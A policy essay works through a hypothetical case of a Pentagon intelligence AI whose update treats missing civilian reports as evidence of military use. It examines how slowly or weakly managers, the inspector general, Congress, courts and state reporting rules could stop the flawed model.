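Suppose an AI company's engineer has a security clearance to maintain its model at one of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies. The model reads surveillance reports and marks buildings that the enemy's army probably uses. After an update, she finds that it treats missing information as a sign of military use. If nobody has reported civilians at a building, the model becomes more confident that there are none, but analysts see only a high score.

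She tells the programme's manager the same day. This is the quickest route, because he can switch off the update that afternoon. But he has promised commanders a working system, and Hegseth's January memorandum ranks delay as the greater danger. He may add a warning to the user guide and leave the model running while somebody investigates. If he does, switching off the update depends on someone else overruling him.

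The colleagues who trained the model are best able to confirm the fault, but most of them have no clearance. She could perhaps show them the same error with invented data, though a security officer would have to approve this first, since the fault may be classified. An enemy who knew about it could hide troops in buildings with many reported civilians. There is therefore good reason to keep the fault secret, although doing so slows the repair.

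Her company's reports to California will probably not include the fault. SB 53 mostly limits critical incidents to cases where somebody has already been hurt or a model has deceived its makers, and she cannot send classified details to a state office. A government evaluator of the kind the SAFE AI Act proposes might have tested the original model but would not necessarily see the update on a secret network.

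She next goes to the Pentagon's inspector general, under the 1998 law. If the office finds her complaint credible and everyone meets the deadlines, the complaint reaches the intelligence committees within 21 days. The manager can argue that it does not qualify, because the law excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters" and an acceptable error rate is arguably a matter of policy. The department has set no maximum error rate she could cite in reply. The inspector general's staff may also have to find an AI specialist with a security clearance before they can decide who is right.

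The committees can call the manager to a closed hearing, and a determined chair can often get a programme changed with a telephone call, but the committees have no simple way to order the model switched off. If the manager brings a chart showing that the model is more accurate than tired analysts, members will find it hard to tell whether this answers the complaint. They could ask a panel of scientists with security clearances to investigate, as the House did with nuclear weapons in 1990. The panel would probably settle the question, but it would take several months.

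The courts are even less likely to help. She has suffered no injury, so a judge would probably dismiss her case. The family of someone killed by mistake would not know that a model was involved, and if they found out, the government could invoke *Reynolds*. A journalist could request the records only after learning that they existed. If she told a journalist about the fault, she could go to prison, and the enemy would learn about it too.

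In this example, several people with clearances learn about the fault within a month, but none of the outside overseers can both understand it and stop the model. The manager can do both, but he has the strongest reason to keep the model running. Hastings-Woodhouse's emergency pause would help more than another committee if it also covered models already in use. The engineer could stop the update on the first day without telling anyone a secret. The manager would then have to persuade somebody else that it was safe to turn it back on.
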